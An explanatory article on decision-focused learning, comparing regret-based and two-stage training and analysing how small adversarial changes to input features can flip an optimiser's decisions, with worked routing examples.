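# Adversarial attacks on decision-focused learning and why prediction error can miss them

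## Two ways to train a model whose predictions feed an optimiser

Decision-focused learning is a way of training machine-learning models whose predictions go into an optimisation problem. Most predictive models learn to come as close as possible to the true values, whereas a decision-focused model learns to make predictions that lead to good decisions, even if the predictions themselves are some way off. Researchers have tried the approach on delivery routes, electricity scheduling, investment portfolios and ship inspections. As with other machine-learning models, a small, deliberate change to the input may spoil the output. In decision-focused learning, such an attack can make the decision much worse while barely changing the accuracy of the predictions, so a check on accuracy alone could miss it.

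### Predict-then-optimise

*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) describes a typical case, a vehicle-routing system that runs several times a day. A model first predicts the travel time on every road in the network from current traffic, the weather, the time of day and whether it is a holiday. A solver (a program that finds the best choice under given constraints) then uses these times to choose a route. This is called predict-then-optimise.

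The model m takes features z, such as traffic and weather, and returns predicted costs m(z). The true costs c are the real travel times, one per road, which nobody knows when the van sets off. A decision x is a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each road on the route, so the route's total time is c·x. Given any costs c, the optimiser returns x*(c), the feasible decision with the lowest total cost. The van therefore follows x*(m(z)), the best route for the predicted times, although the best route in hindsight would have been x*(c).

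Only the costs are uncertain in this set-up. The constraints, such as the rule that the roads on a route must connect, are known in advance. Almost all the work that Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) survey in *Decision-Focused Learning* makes the same assumption, because a wrong prediction about a constraint could produce a plan that nobody can carry out.

### The two training objectives

Both ways of training start from N past examples, each a pair of features zᵢ and true costs cᵢ. Two-stage learning leaves the optimiser out of training altogether. It looks for the model with the smallest prediction error, usually the mean squared error (MSE):

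(1/N) Σ ‖m(zᵢ) − cᵢ‖²

The optimiser comes in only once the model is finished. Decision-focused learning looks for the model with the smallest average regret:

(1/N) Σ [ cᵢ·x*(m(zᵢ)) − cᵢ·x*(cᵢ) ]

Regret is how much longer the van's chosen route takes than the fastest one, measured in true travel times. The predictions affect it only through the route they lead to. Regret is never negative, and it is zero whenever the chosen route is as fast as any other. If the model predicted a travel time of zero for every road, all routes would tie, and counting the best of them would give the model zero regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by counting the worst of the tied routes.

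Suppose two roads lead to the destination and the true times are 20 and 25 minutes. Predictions of 40 and 41 minutes are badly wrong but have zero regret, because the van still takes the faster road. Predictions of 24 and 23 minutes are much closer, but they send the van down the slower road, for a regret of five minutes. Squared error counts the prediction error on every road, including back streets that no sensible route would use, while regret measures only the minutes added by choosing a slower route. A perfect model would score zero on both, but real models make errors, and Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018) point out in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* that training implicitly trades off where those errors fall.

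Two-stage learning remains common in practice, partly because it takes less computation. Decision-focused training usually has to solve the optimisation problem for each example on each pass through the data, which takes a lot of computation when the problem is slow to solve even once.

### Why regret has no useful gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. For regret, this calculation multiplies three quantities, the second of which causes problems: how regret changes with the decision, how the decision changes with the predicted costs, and how the predicted costs change with the weights.

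With the earlier predictions of 24 and 23 minutes, the van takes the slower road and regret is 5. Lowering the first prediction from 24 to 23.9 changes neither the road nor the regret, so the slope of regret is zero even though the decision is wrong. The slope stays zero until the two predictions cross, where regret drops abruptly to zero and the slope is undefined.

The same happens wherever the decision is discrete, and also in linear programs (problems with a linear objective and linear constraints), even though their decisions can vary continuously. The feasible decisions of a linear program form a flat-sided solid, and one of its corners is always optimal. There are finitely many corners, so as the costs vary smoothly, the decision stays the same and then jumps to another corner. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (Spitzer and Sanson,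 2026) expresses this as a distance. When the best decision for a cost vector is unique, every cost vector within a certain radius of it leads to the same decision. Multiplying all the costs by ten leaves the decision unchanged and makes the radius ten times larger.

With some strictly convex objectives, such as certain quadratic ones, the decision instead shifts gradually with the costs, and a program can compute exact derivatives. But many planning problems are linear or discrete. In these problems, an attacker who tries to raise regret by following its gradient meets the same flat regions, where the gradient is zero, and this affects how they can compute an attack.

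### Surrogate losses

Regret has no usable slope, so training methods replace it with a surrogate loss, a smoother function that has one. These methods fall into four main families.

**A convex upper bound.** Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed the best-known surrogate, SPO+ (the letters stand for "smart predict, then optimise"):

SPO+ = max over feasible x of (c − 2m(z))·x + 2m(z)·x*(c) − c·x*(c)

Elmachtoub and Grigas derive SPO+ from regret in three steps. They take the maximum over all feasible decisions instead of only those that are optimal for the prediction, fix a free multiplier at 2, and replace the lowest predicted cost with the predicted cost of the truly best decision. Each step can only raise the value, so SPO+ is never below regret. It is also convex in the predictions, so any local minimum is a global one. In the two-road example it equals max(0, 5 − 2d), where d is the predicted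 time on the slow road minus the predicted time on the fast one. The predictions of 24 and 23 give d = −1 and a loss of 7, and following the slope downhill now moves both predictions in the right direction. Elmachtoub and Grigas also prove that, if the data distribution is fully known, minimising SPO+ also minimises regret under mild conditions, which include a cost distribution symmetric about its mean.

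The formula also affects robustness. The loss reaches zero only when d is at least 2.5, half the true gap between the roads, so training continues after the decision is right. With a contrastive loss, which compares the true best decision with the one the model currently leads to, training can stop as soon as the right road is ahead by any amount. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*. Among predictions at which training with an ordinary solver would stop, the smallest shift in costs that can change the right decision to a wrong one is at least as large under SPO+ as under the contrastive loss. The theorem covers shifts in the predicted costs, but not how far a change in the features would move those costs.

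**Smoothing the optimiser.** During training, Wilder and colleagues allow fractional decisions and add a small penalty on the squared size of the decision vector, which turns a linear program into a quadratic one. The solution then changes continuously with the predictions instead of jumping between corners of the feasible region, and its derivative can be computed from the equations that any optimum must satisfy. The researchers remove the penalty when the model goes into use.

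Smoothing alone may not be enough. Mandi and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the optimiser chooses w between 0 and 1 to minimise y·w. The true y is 4, so the best w is 0. Without smoothing, any negative prediction of y leads to w = 1 and a regret of 4. With a smoothing strength of 6, regret slopes for predictions between −6 and 0 but is still flat below −6, so a model that starts there has no gradient to learn from. Much stronger smoothing would outweigh the real objective. On shortest-path, knapsack and facility-location problems, they found that minimising a surrogate such as SPO+ with the smoothed solver gave consistently lower regret than minimising regret directly.

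In *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020) add random noise to the predicted costs, solve the problem many times and average the decisions. If the predictions are 24 minutes for the fast road and 23 for the other, the van might take the fast road in four draws out of ten. That share rises slightly if the fast road's predicted time falls slightly. Berthet and colleagues prove that the average decision is differentiable everywhere and nowhere locally constant. The method works with any existing solver.

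Spitzer and Sanson show that if the predicted costs are very large compared with the noise, every draw returns the same decision and the training signal disappears. If the costs are very small, the noise alone determines the decision. The noise level usually stays fixed during training while the size of the predictions drifts, so a method can start well and then stop working. To address this, they control the scale of the predicted costs.

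Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Focused Learning: Through the Lens of Learning to Rank*, use ranking losses to train the model to put a pool of feasible decisions in the same order as the true costs do. A pointwise loss compares the predicted and true cost of each decision separately, a pairwise loss checks which of two decisions has the lower cost, and a listwise loss looks at the whole pool. In their small example, two predictions have the same squared error, 45, and the same pointwise loss, but the one that leads to the wrong decision has a pairwise loss of 4 and the one that leads to the right decision has a pairwise loss of 0. These losses can be evaluated without the solver, which runs only occasionally to add decisions to the pool. According to the survey by Mandi and colleagues, solving for about 5% of the predictions is often adequate.

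### What an attacker could change, and what they might know

An attacker could interfere at three points. The main subject here is the input attack, or evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the features given to a trained model. The model receives z + δ instead of z, where the size of δ must stay within a perturbation budget. The true travel times do not change and the optimiser works correctly, but it works on bad predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something harmful. In label drift, the true outcomes change between training and use. An attacker will seldom control real travel times or electricity prices, so researchers mostly treat the adversary in label drift as a way to study the worst case.

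Input attacks were developed for image classifiers, where success is easy to define because the label either changes or does not. Mandi and colleagues argue in their survey that, for this reason, the attacks do not carry over straightforwardly to decision-focused learning. This objection seems weaker for discrete decisions than for plain regression, since a route, like a label, either changes or stays the same. Farhat (2023) did adapt the attacks in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, with one aimed at prediction error and another at regret.

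How much the attacker knows makes a large difference. Farhat's decision-focused attack uses the trained model's gradient, the surrogate loss from its training and the true costs, which is close to complete knowledge. The true costs are the least realistic part, because nobody has them when the decision is made. A real attacker would need a substitute, such as the model's prediction on the unaltered input, which Farhat mentions as another possible reference point. Other information is easier to obtain, such as a public road map and the aim of reaching the destination quickly. For poisoning, the attacker may not need to know how the victim trained the model. Kinsey, Tuck, Sinha and Nguyen showed in 2023, as the survey reports, that poisoning attacks designed against two-stage models can transfer to decision-focused ones, although such attacks take a lot of computation.

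Who could tamper with the input depends on who supplies it. In energy scheduling, operators use wind forecasts to plan generation, or predicted prices to decide when to charge a battery. One of Farhat's test problems uses data from the Irish electricity market, with eight features for each half-hour of the day, including weather conditions and projected load. Someone with access to the weather feed could alter such features, and so could a market participant who supplies load figures and profits from a bad schedule. Routing models may use live data from applications such as Google Maps and Waze, whose users could contribute false data. Elmachtoub and Grigas list news and social media, where almost anyone can post, among the usual inputs for portfolio problems.

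Most bad input probably has more ordinary causes than an attack. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) mentions adversarial errors but concentrates on faulty sensors, late reporting, socioeconomic data that are out of date when a disaster strikes, and patients who misreport whether they take their medicine. Its method guards against the worst disturbance within a fixed bound, so the mathematics is the same whether the cause is a broken sensor or an attacker.

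## Why accurate predictions and good decisions can come apart

As in the earlier example with two roads, a closer prediction can lead to a worse decision when choosing between two items. *Analyzing Local Structure in Predict+Optimize Loss Functions* (Kuiper, 2025) illustrates this with items whose true values are 2 and 2.5. The optimiser picks the item with the higher predicted value, and regret is the value lost by picking the wrong one. The prediction (1, 4) is off by 1 and 1.5, so its MSE is (1 + 2.25)/2 = 1.625, but it correctly ranks the second item higher, so regret is zero. The prediction (2.4, 2.3) is off by only 0.4 and 0.2, for an MSE of 0.10, but it ranks the first item higher, so regret is 0.5.

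Overestimating the better item or underestimating the worse one adds to the prediction error without changing the choice. The survey by Mandi and colleagues gives a similar example with two items worth 2.5 and 3. The predictions (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 2) have the same squared error, since each is too low by 1 on one item. The first underestimates the worse item, which leaves the choice unchanged, but the second underestimates the better item enough to reverse it.

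### Regions of predictions that lead to the same decision

If the two predicted values are the coordinates of a point on a plane, every point above the diagonal leads to the second item and every point below it to the first. Problems with more possible decisions have more regions. For a linear objective, the region belonging to a decision v contains every cost vector q for which

q·v ≤ q·w for every other feasible decision w.

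None of these inequalities has a constant term, so if two vectors satisfy them all, their sum does too, as does any positive multiple of either vector. The vectors that satisfy them therefore form a convex cone, a wedge that starts at the origin and widens without end. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning: When and Why Traditional Prediction Models Fail*, notes that integer problems with linear objectives divide into cones in the same way. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, call the boundary between two neighbouring cones a wall.

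Predictions affect regret only through the decision, so all predictions that lead to the same decision have the same regret. If a driver chooses among three roads that actually take 20, 25 and 40 minutes, the regret is 0, 5 or 20 minutes, depending on the road chosen. The prediction error can still vary widely among predictions that lead to the same choice.

In the simplest case, regret is the same as the error of an ordinary two-class classifier. Elmachtoub and Grigas consider a decision between −1/2 and 1/2 whose true cost per unit is either −1 or 1. Only the sign of the predicted cost matters, and regret is 0 if the sign is right and 1 if it is wrong.

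Two kinds of error can be very large and still harmless. One is an error of scale, since multiplying every prediction by the same positive number keeps the decisions in the same order. For the two items above, the prediction (2000, 2500) has an MSE of about 5.1 million and zero regret. (A negative multiplier would reverse the order.)

The other is a constant error, provided that every decision chooses exactly one item. Adding k to every prediction then adds k to the predicted value of every feasible decision. When decisions contain different numbers of items, a constant error can change which one is chosen. Suppose a van can take either two roads of 10 minutes each or one direct road of 25 minutes. Adding 10 minutes to every road makes the totals 40 and 35, so the van switches to the direct road, which is slower. In general, a change in the predictions has no effect on the decision if it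 adds the same amount to the predicted value of every feasible decision. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues use this rule to simplify their problem.

### The one-way bound

Although large errors can be harmless, a small error cannot do much damage when the objective is linear. Let ĉ = m(z) be the predicted costs, x̂ the decision they lead to, and x* the best decision for the true costs c. Regret is c·(x̂ − x*), which splits into two parts:

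c·(x̂ − x*) = (c − ĉ)·(x̂ − x*) + ĉ·(x̂ − x*)

The last part is never positive, because x̂ has the lowest cost under the predictions. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product that remains is at most the length of one vector times the length of the other. This gives

regret ≤ ‖ĉ − c‖ · ‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ ‖ĉ − c‖ · D

where D is the diameter of the feasible set, meaning the largest distance between any two feasible decisions. Liu gives this proof for general measures of length. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, state the same bound for averages, so a model with a small average error also has a small average regret.

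In the two-item problem, the decisions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so D is √2, or about 1.41. The prediction (2.4, 2.3) has an error of length 0.45, so its regret can be at most 0.63, and its actual regret is 0.5. The prediction (1, 4) has a bound of 2.55 but zero regret. The bound can also be exact. A prediction just on the wrong side of (2.25, 2.25) has an error of length 0.354, and its regret equals the bound of 0.5.

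Zero regret, however, does not limit how large the prediction error can be. It shows only that the prediction lies in the right cone, or in the cone of an equally good decision, and these cones are unbounded.

For large problems, the guarantee can also be weak at error levels that look small. Suppose a grid has 40 roads, every route uses eight of them, and the MSE is 1 squared minute per road. The error vector then has length √40, or about 6.3. Two routes with no road in common are a distance of 4 apart, so the bound allows a regret of about 25 minutes. To cause that much regret, the error would have to fall entirely on the 16 roads of the two routes, adding 1.58 minutes to each road of the fast one and taking 1.58 minutes off each road of the slow one. An error with the same MSE that only added time to the other 24 roads would cause no regret.

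Errors that arise by chance are seldom aligned to do this much harm. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues study the average regret when a nearly perfect model makes an error of size ε. The error changes the decision only if the true costs lie within roughly ε of a wall, and the share of such cases is proportional to ε. In those cases the two decisions have almost equal true costs, so the regret is also proportional to ε. Average regret therefore shrinks with ε², which is faster than the bound suggests. Only the part of the error that points across a wall affects this average. They tested the rate with a triangle, a pentagon and a cube as feasible sets, and found exponents between 1.980 and 2.016.

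The result also helps in deciding where to improve accuracy. In one example, a battery buys and sells power over 24 hours, and a fixed number of simulated price scenarios has to cover two kinds of uncertainty. One moves all prices together, and the other moves peak and off-peak prices in alternating directions. Using more of the scenarios for the variation that affects the decision gave 30.8% lower regret than splitting them evenly.

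The ε² result holds only if cases are spread smoothly, errors are not concentrated on cases near a decision boundary, and the model is almost right. An attacker can choose both the case and the direction of the error, and need not start from an accurate model.

### When training on regret pays

The true costs are usually uncertain even when the features are known, since two rainy Mondays can have different traffic. With a linear objective, the best decision depends only on the average cost given the features. A model that predicted this average perfectly would therefore lead to the best possible decisions, however it was trained. The two training methods give different results when the model cannot represent that average or has limited data to learn it from. The theory comparing them assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover inputs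 that someone has altered.

A model is misspecified if no setting of its weights reproduces the true relationship, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with two roads whose costs depend nonlinearly on a single feature. The model fits one straight line per road to 20 data points, and the van switches roads where the lines cross. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the van takes the wrong road for a range of feature values. The lines trained on regret fit the data very poorly but have zero training regret. Any pair of lines would also have zero training regret if they crossed at a feature value between 0.8 and 0.9, with the better road's line lower on each side. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest that adding some squared error to the training loss would avoid lines that fit so poorly.

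In their shortest-path experiments, the advantage of regret-based training generally grew as the true relationship became less linear. Better decisions can come with less accurate predictions. In *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, Tan, Mao and colleagues often found lower decision loss together with higher prediction loss on transport and portfolio problems.

Regret training can do more than place unavoidable errors where they do least harm. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can also help when each prediction is as good as it can be. This can happen when the objective multiplies two predicted quantities. For example, a delivery company deciding where to put a depot might multiply customer demand by travel time. Two-stage learning predicts the average of each and multiplies the averages, which gives the wrong average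 for the product if demand and travel time rise and fall together.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and neither the demand model nor the travel-time model has weather as a feature. Demand is 10 parcels on dry days and 30 on wet days. The trip from a city-centre depot takes 10 minutes on dry days and 30 on wet days, while the trip from a motorway depot always takes 22. The models correctly predict an average demand of 20 parcels and an average trip of 20 minutes from the city centre. Multiplying average demand by average trip time gives 400 parcel-minutes a day for the city centre and 440 for the motorway, so two-stage learning picks the city centre. But the city centre's actual average is (10 × 10 + 30 × 30)/2 = 500 parcel-minutes a day, so the motorway depot was the better choice.

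Cameron and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two methods' costs can grow without limit as the problem gets larger. In their construction, at least one of the two multiplied quantities is always zero, so their product is always zero. But both averages are positive, so the two-stage method avoids options whose true cost is zero.

They also simulated opening one of 20 possible sites for 20 customers. For half the sites, they varied the correlation between demand and travel time across 11 levels from −1 to 1. Training on the decision matched the best achievable result at every level. Two-stage learning fell further behind as positive correlation grew, because it underestimated the cost of the correlated sites and tended to choose one of them. With negative correlation, it greatly overestimated those costs but still tended to choose the right site.

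This evidence comes from synthetic data. Cameron and colleagues found published applications in bus planning, ride-sharing and supply chains that multiply such predictions together, but no public raw data to measure the loss with. Regret training is also not the only possible remedy. Their benchmark for the best achievable result still used prediction, but it estimated the average of each product directly.

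### When two-stage learning does as well or better

Cameron and colleagues also show that two-stage learning with perfect averages is optimal if the objective is linear in the predicted quantities, as in the routing problem, or if the quantities it multiplies together are independent given the features. In these cases, regret training can help only when the predictive model is imperfect.

Training on regret can even do worse than two-stage training, which fits the costs by least squares, when the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its weights gives the true average cost. Hu and colleagues show this with a single decision between −1 and 1. The feature x is spread evenly over the same range, and the true cost is x plus noise. The model predicts x − θ, so the decision switches at x = θ, and the right value of θ is zero. Least squares estimates θ from all the observed costs,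 and its regret is σ²/(2n), where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of examples. In their simulations, the regret of the regret-trained model fell only at about n^(−2/3). With ten times as much data, regret becomes ten times smaller under two-stage training but less than five times smaller under regret training.

The difference arises because regret has flat regions. Moving θ between two neighbouring observations of x changes no decision in the training data, so regret stays the same. But squared error changes whenever θ moves, and observations far from the switching point help to locate that point.

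Hu and colleagues prove general versions for linear objectives. The advantage of two-stage learning in their guarantees depends on how rare near-ties are between the best and second-best decisions. If the share of cases where the two differ in value by less than δ shrinks at least as fast as δ^α, the guarantees are roughly n^(−(1+α)/2) for two-stage learning and n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for regret training. The example has α = 1. With no limit on near-ties (α = 0), both rates are n^(−1/2), so two-stage learning has no advantage.

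Their shortest-path experiment compares both situations on a grid of 40 roads, using SPO+ because exact regret was too hard to minimise. Two-stage learning did better when the model contained the right polynomial terms. SPO+ did better when the model was a straight line, although its regret could still be high. With a flexible kernel model, which can approximate many curves, two-stage learning again did better and came close to the correctly specified model. Choosing a more flexible model can thus improve decisions more than changing the loss. The kernel comparison is not entirely even, because above 500 examples the researchers trained the SPO+ version with a less exact method to save computation.

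When the objective is smooth and nonlinear, as in deciding how much stock to order, predicting an average is generally not enough, and the model has to estimate a whole probability distribution. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares fitting that distribution by maximum likelihood with fitting it to the decision. If the model is well-specified and there is enough data, regret under maximum likelihood is no more likely to exceed any given threshold than regret under the decision-based fit. Both regrets fall at the same rate, 1/n, so the advantage of maximum likelihood is in the size of the remaining error. Near the optimum, regret is roughly a quadratic function of the errors in the fitted parameters, and maximum likelihood makes those errors as small as possible in large samples.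 If the model is misspecified, the order reverses and fitting to the decision does better.

That result describes what happens with unlimited data, where regret training is preferable even if the model is only slightly misspecified, as almost every real model is. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) derives results for finite samples. It measures misspecification by how much worse the maximum-likelihood decision would be, with unlimited data, than the best decision the model can produce. Fitting to the decision makes high regret less likely when this gap is large, but maximum likelihood can still be safer when the model is nearly right. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) finds that fitting to the decision does better than maximum likelihood when misspecification is large relative to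 the noise in the data. In that case, choosing the decision with the best average result in the data, without fitting a distribution, does better still.

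## How a small input change causes a costly decision

An input attack changes the decision only if it moves the predicted costs from one decision's cone into another's. Whether a small change can do this depends on how close the predictions are to a wall between cones and how strongly they respond to the input.

### Decision margin and robustness radius

The decision margin is the distance from the predicted costs to the nearest wall. If the predictions move by less than this, in any direction, the optimiser still chooses the same decision. Let ĉ be the predicted costs and v the decision they lead to. For a linear objective, the margin is

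min over other feasible decisions w of ĉ·(w − v) / ‖w − v‖

The numerator is the predicted gap, which is how much more w would cost than v if the predictions were right. Dividing it by the distance between the two decisions turns it into a distance between predictions. Liu calls this formula the "distance to degeneracy", and Spitzer and Sanson use the same quantity as their radius.

In a linear program, the margin depends only on the neighbouring corners, so even a large problem doesn't require comparing every decision. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, calculate the margin from reduced costs, which solvers commonly report with the solution. A reduced cost is the rise in the total per unit of a variable that the optimal decision leaves at zero, after the other variables have adjusted. Dividing each reduced cost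 by the length of that adjustment and taking the smallest result gives the margin and shows which switch of decision is closest.

The margin measures how stable a decision is, but a stable decision can still be wrong. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (Liu, Grigas and colleagues, 2023) uses the margin to choose which customers a retailer should survey before setting personalised prices. If the margin is large, a slightly better prediction would probably lead to the same price, so the retailer can save the cost of surveying that customer.

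An attacker controls the features, and can move the predictions only through them. The robustness radius is the smallest change to the input that alters the decision. For a linear model, m(z) = Mz + b, a change δ in the features shifts the predicted costs by Mδ, as Caunhye and colleagues note. Suppose there are only two decisions, v and w, and the predicted gap between them is g. After the change, the gap is

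g + s·δ, where s = Mᵀ(w − v)

Each entry of s is the amount by which the gap grows when one feature rises by one unit. The most damaging change of a given length points directly against s, and it lowers the gap by that length times ‖s‖. The gap reaches zero when

‖δ‖ = g / ‖s‖

The robustness radius is therefore the predicted gap divided by the gap's sensitivity to the input. With more than two decisions, the radius is the smallest such ratio among the alternatives. The alternative with the second-best predicted cost may not be the first to replace the chosen decision as the input changes. For example, an alternative with a gap of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.1 needs an input change of 5, while one with a gap of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.8 needs only 1.25.

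The sensitivity also depends on the form of the perturbation budget. Suppose eight features each change the gap by 0.1 per unit. If the budget limits the straight-line length of the change, the sensitivity is 0.1 × √8, or about 0.28, and a gap of 1 has a radius of about 3.5. If the budget instead lets every feature change by up to the same amount, the sensitivity is 8 × 0.1, or 0.8, and the radius is 1.25. Farhat uses the second kind of budget. In the electricity problem it covers 384 numbers, eight for each of 48 half-hours, so changes that look negligible one at a time can add up.

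A neural network's sensitivity varies from one input to the next, so this formula, which uses the slope at the current input, gives only an estimate.

Some feasible sets have curved boundaries, with no corners for the decision to jump between. Almost any change in the predictions then moves the decision slightly, so the margin is zero even though the harm may be tiny. The useful quantity in this case is the speed at which the decision moves. El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, prove that two cost vectors lead to decisions no further apart than

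‖ĉ₁ − ĉ₂‖ / (μ × the length of the shorter vector)

where μ measures how curved the boundary is. They treat the length of the predicted cost vector as a measure of confidence, and define a stricter version of regret that adds a penalty when the prediction is close to zero.

### Rescaling the predictions

If a linear model's predictions all become ten times larger, the predicted gap and its sensitivity to the input both grow tenfold, so their ratio and the robustness radius stay the same. But the decision margin grows tenfold, and the MSE can change enormously. A model with a larger margin is therefore not necessarily harder to attack, since its predictions may just be on a larger scale. The same applies to the confidence measure El Balghiti and colleagues use.

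One method that Spitzer and Sanson propose divides each predicted cost vector by its length. This leaves the decision for every input unchanged, so it cannot change the robustness radius either. They also show that limiting the length of the predictions limits how large the margin can be but doesn't guarantee a minimum, because a cost vector of any length can lie right next to a boundary where the decision changes. They leave open how to enforce a minimum margin.

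Multiplying the model's predictions by a positive constant does not change the radius, so an attacker can compute it from a copy of the model that is correct only up to such a constant. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) shows that, for some feasible sets, an attacker who can submit any input can recover such a copy of a linear model from its decisions alone. The method concentrates on inputs near the walls of the attacker's current copy, where a small change can switch the decision.

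### An example with two routes

Suppose a lorry can take a coast road or a motorway, and today the trip takes 4 hours by the coast road and 5 by the motorway. One of the prediction model's features is a congestion reading from a traffic feed. If an attacker lowers the reading by d, the predicted time falls by 0.2d on the coast road and by d on the motorway. The true times stay the same.

Model A predicts the times exactly, (4.0, 5.0). Model B predicts (6.0, 6.2). Both respond to the reading in the same way, and both send the lorry along the coast. When d = 0.5, model A's predictions become (3.9, 4.5). Its MSE rises from 0 to 0.13, but the coast road still looks faster, so regret stays at zero. Model B's predictions become (5.9, 5.7). Its MSE falls from 2.72 to 2.05, but the motorway now looks faster, so the lorry takes it and loses an hour, which is 25% of the best possible time.

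The input change shrinks the predicted gap by 0.8d in both models. Model A starts with a gap of 1, so its decision flips at d = 1/0.8 = 1.25. Model B starts with a gap of 0.2, so its decision flips at d = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

The one-way bound from the previous section limits regret to the length of the prediction error times the distance between the two decisions, which is √2 here. For model A at d = 0.5, this gives 0.51 × 1.41 = 0.72 hours. Regret in this example can only be 0 or 1, so a bound below 1 guarantees that the lorry takes the right road. For model B, the bound is 2.86 hours, which rules out neither outcome. The attack lowered this bound from 3.30 hours even though it made the decision wrong.

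Even for model A, the guarantee holds only up to d = 0.69, well before the decision flips. The bound allows for an error in the worst direction, but lowering the congestion reading makes both roads look faster, so part of the effect cancels out.

An operator who does not know the true times can use the decision margin instead. Liu describes such a check for statistical uncertainty, in which the decision is safe if every plausible prediction differs from the original by less than the margin. An input attack moves the predictions by about 1.02d in total. Model B's margin is 0.2/√2, or 0.14, so the check guarantees that the decision stays the same for d up to about 0.14, but not that the original decision was right.

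### When a flipped decision is expensive

Two more models with the same sensitivity help distinguish prediction error from fragility. Model C adds ten hours to both of model A's predictions. Model D predicts times that are close to the truth but almost equal to each other.

| Model | Predicted hours | MSE before the attack | MSE at d = 0.5 | Regret at d = 0.5 | Decision flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
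| A | (4.0, 5.0) | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | d = 1.25 |
| B | (6.0, 6.2) | 2.72 | 2.05 | 1 hour | d = 0.25 |
| C | (14.0, 15.0) | 100 | 94.13 | 0 | d = 1.25 |
| D | (4.4, 4.6) | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1 hour | d = 0.25 |

The attack raises MSE for models A and D and lowers it for B and C, but it harms only B and D. The change in error under attack therefore does not measure harm.

The error on clean (unaltered) inputs is more informative, mainly when it is small. A small input change can cause a large loss only if the model understates the true gap, which requires some prediction error. Model D has the smallest MSE possible for a predicted gap of 0.2, so any model with a lower MSE must predict a larger gap. A large clean error is a weaker signal because it may leave the gap unchanged, as in model C.

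A tiny input change can also flip an accurate model's decision, but only when the options are almost equally good. Suppose the coast road is truly faster by 0.1, 1 and 3 hours on three different days. A model that predicts these gaps exactly, with the same sensitivity of 0.8, changes its decision at d = 0.125, 1.25 and 3.75. An attacker limited to d = 0.5 can change the decision only on days with a true gap of 0.4 hours or less, so the lorry never loses more than 0.4 hours. A model that predicts a gap of 0.2 hours on all three days also has zero regret on clean inputs, but its decision flips at d = 0.25 on each of them, including the day when the wrong road takes three hours longer.

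For two options and a model that initially chooses correctly, the loss from a flip is at most

sensitivity × size of the input change + (true gap − predicted gap)

For an accurate model, the second term is zero, so the possible loss grows only in proportion to the size of the attack. For an inaccurate model, the loss can be as large as the amount by which the model underestimated the gap, even when the attack is very small.

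Liu proves that, for linear objectives, regret never falls when predictions start at the true costs and move away in a straight line. An attack that pushes an exact linear model further in one direction therefore always raises its prediction error, while its regret rises or stays the same. Model B's predictions do not start at the true costs, so its error and regret can move in opposite directions.

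An attacker can change more decisions when more inputs have predictions near a boundary where the decision changes. The guarantees for two-stage learning described earlier depend on how rare near-ties are between the true options, but the attacker exploits near-ties in the predictions. A model like B can predict many near-ties even when the true options are usually well apart.

### Whether regret training leads to fragile models

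The example shows that a model with zero regret can be fragile, but not that regret training usually produces such models. Models A and B both have zero regret on this one day, so regret gives no reason to prefer either. Other days in the training data may rule out model B.

Suppose the true times fall as model A predicts when congestion really is lower. On a day with a reading 0.5 lower, the trip takes 3.9 hours by the coast and 4.5 by the motorway. Model B would choose the motorway and have a regret of 0.6 hours. Model B can therefore keep zero regret only if the training data contain no similar days with readings between 0.25 and 1.25 lower.

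The earlier one-feature example from Elmachtoub and Grigas also shows how data can limit fragility. With a single feature, the robustness radius is the distance from the feature's value to the point where the two predicted cost lines cross. Every pair of lines with zero training regret crosses between 0.8 and 0.9, so for any input outside that interval, the radii of any two such pairs differ by at most 0.1, however badly the lines fit the costs. A tiny change can flip the decision near the point where the least-squares lines cross, even though the true costs of the two roads differ there.

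With many features, the training data cannot cover every combination of values, and an attacker can choose one unlike anything in it. Low training regret is then weak evidence of how the model will behave on such an input.

Surrogate losses may encourage a margin where regret does not. In the earlier two-road example, SPO+ reaches zero only when the predicted gap is at least half the true gap. The loss is zero for model A and 0.6 for model B, so training would keep widening model B's gap until it reached 0.5. If the sensitivity stayed at 0.8, the decision would then flip at d = 0.625 instead of 0.25.

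But training can also reduce SPO+ by making the predictions larger. Multiplying model B's predictions by ten gives (60, 62), whose gap of 2 is more than enough for zero SPO+ loss. The sensitivity also grows tenfold, so the decision still flips at d = 0.25. Caunhye and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from SPO+, so their loss reaches zero only when the predicted gap is at least the whole true gap. For a linear model with no limit on its weights, this doesn't change the decisions, because doubling the weights turns one version into the other.

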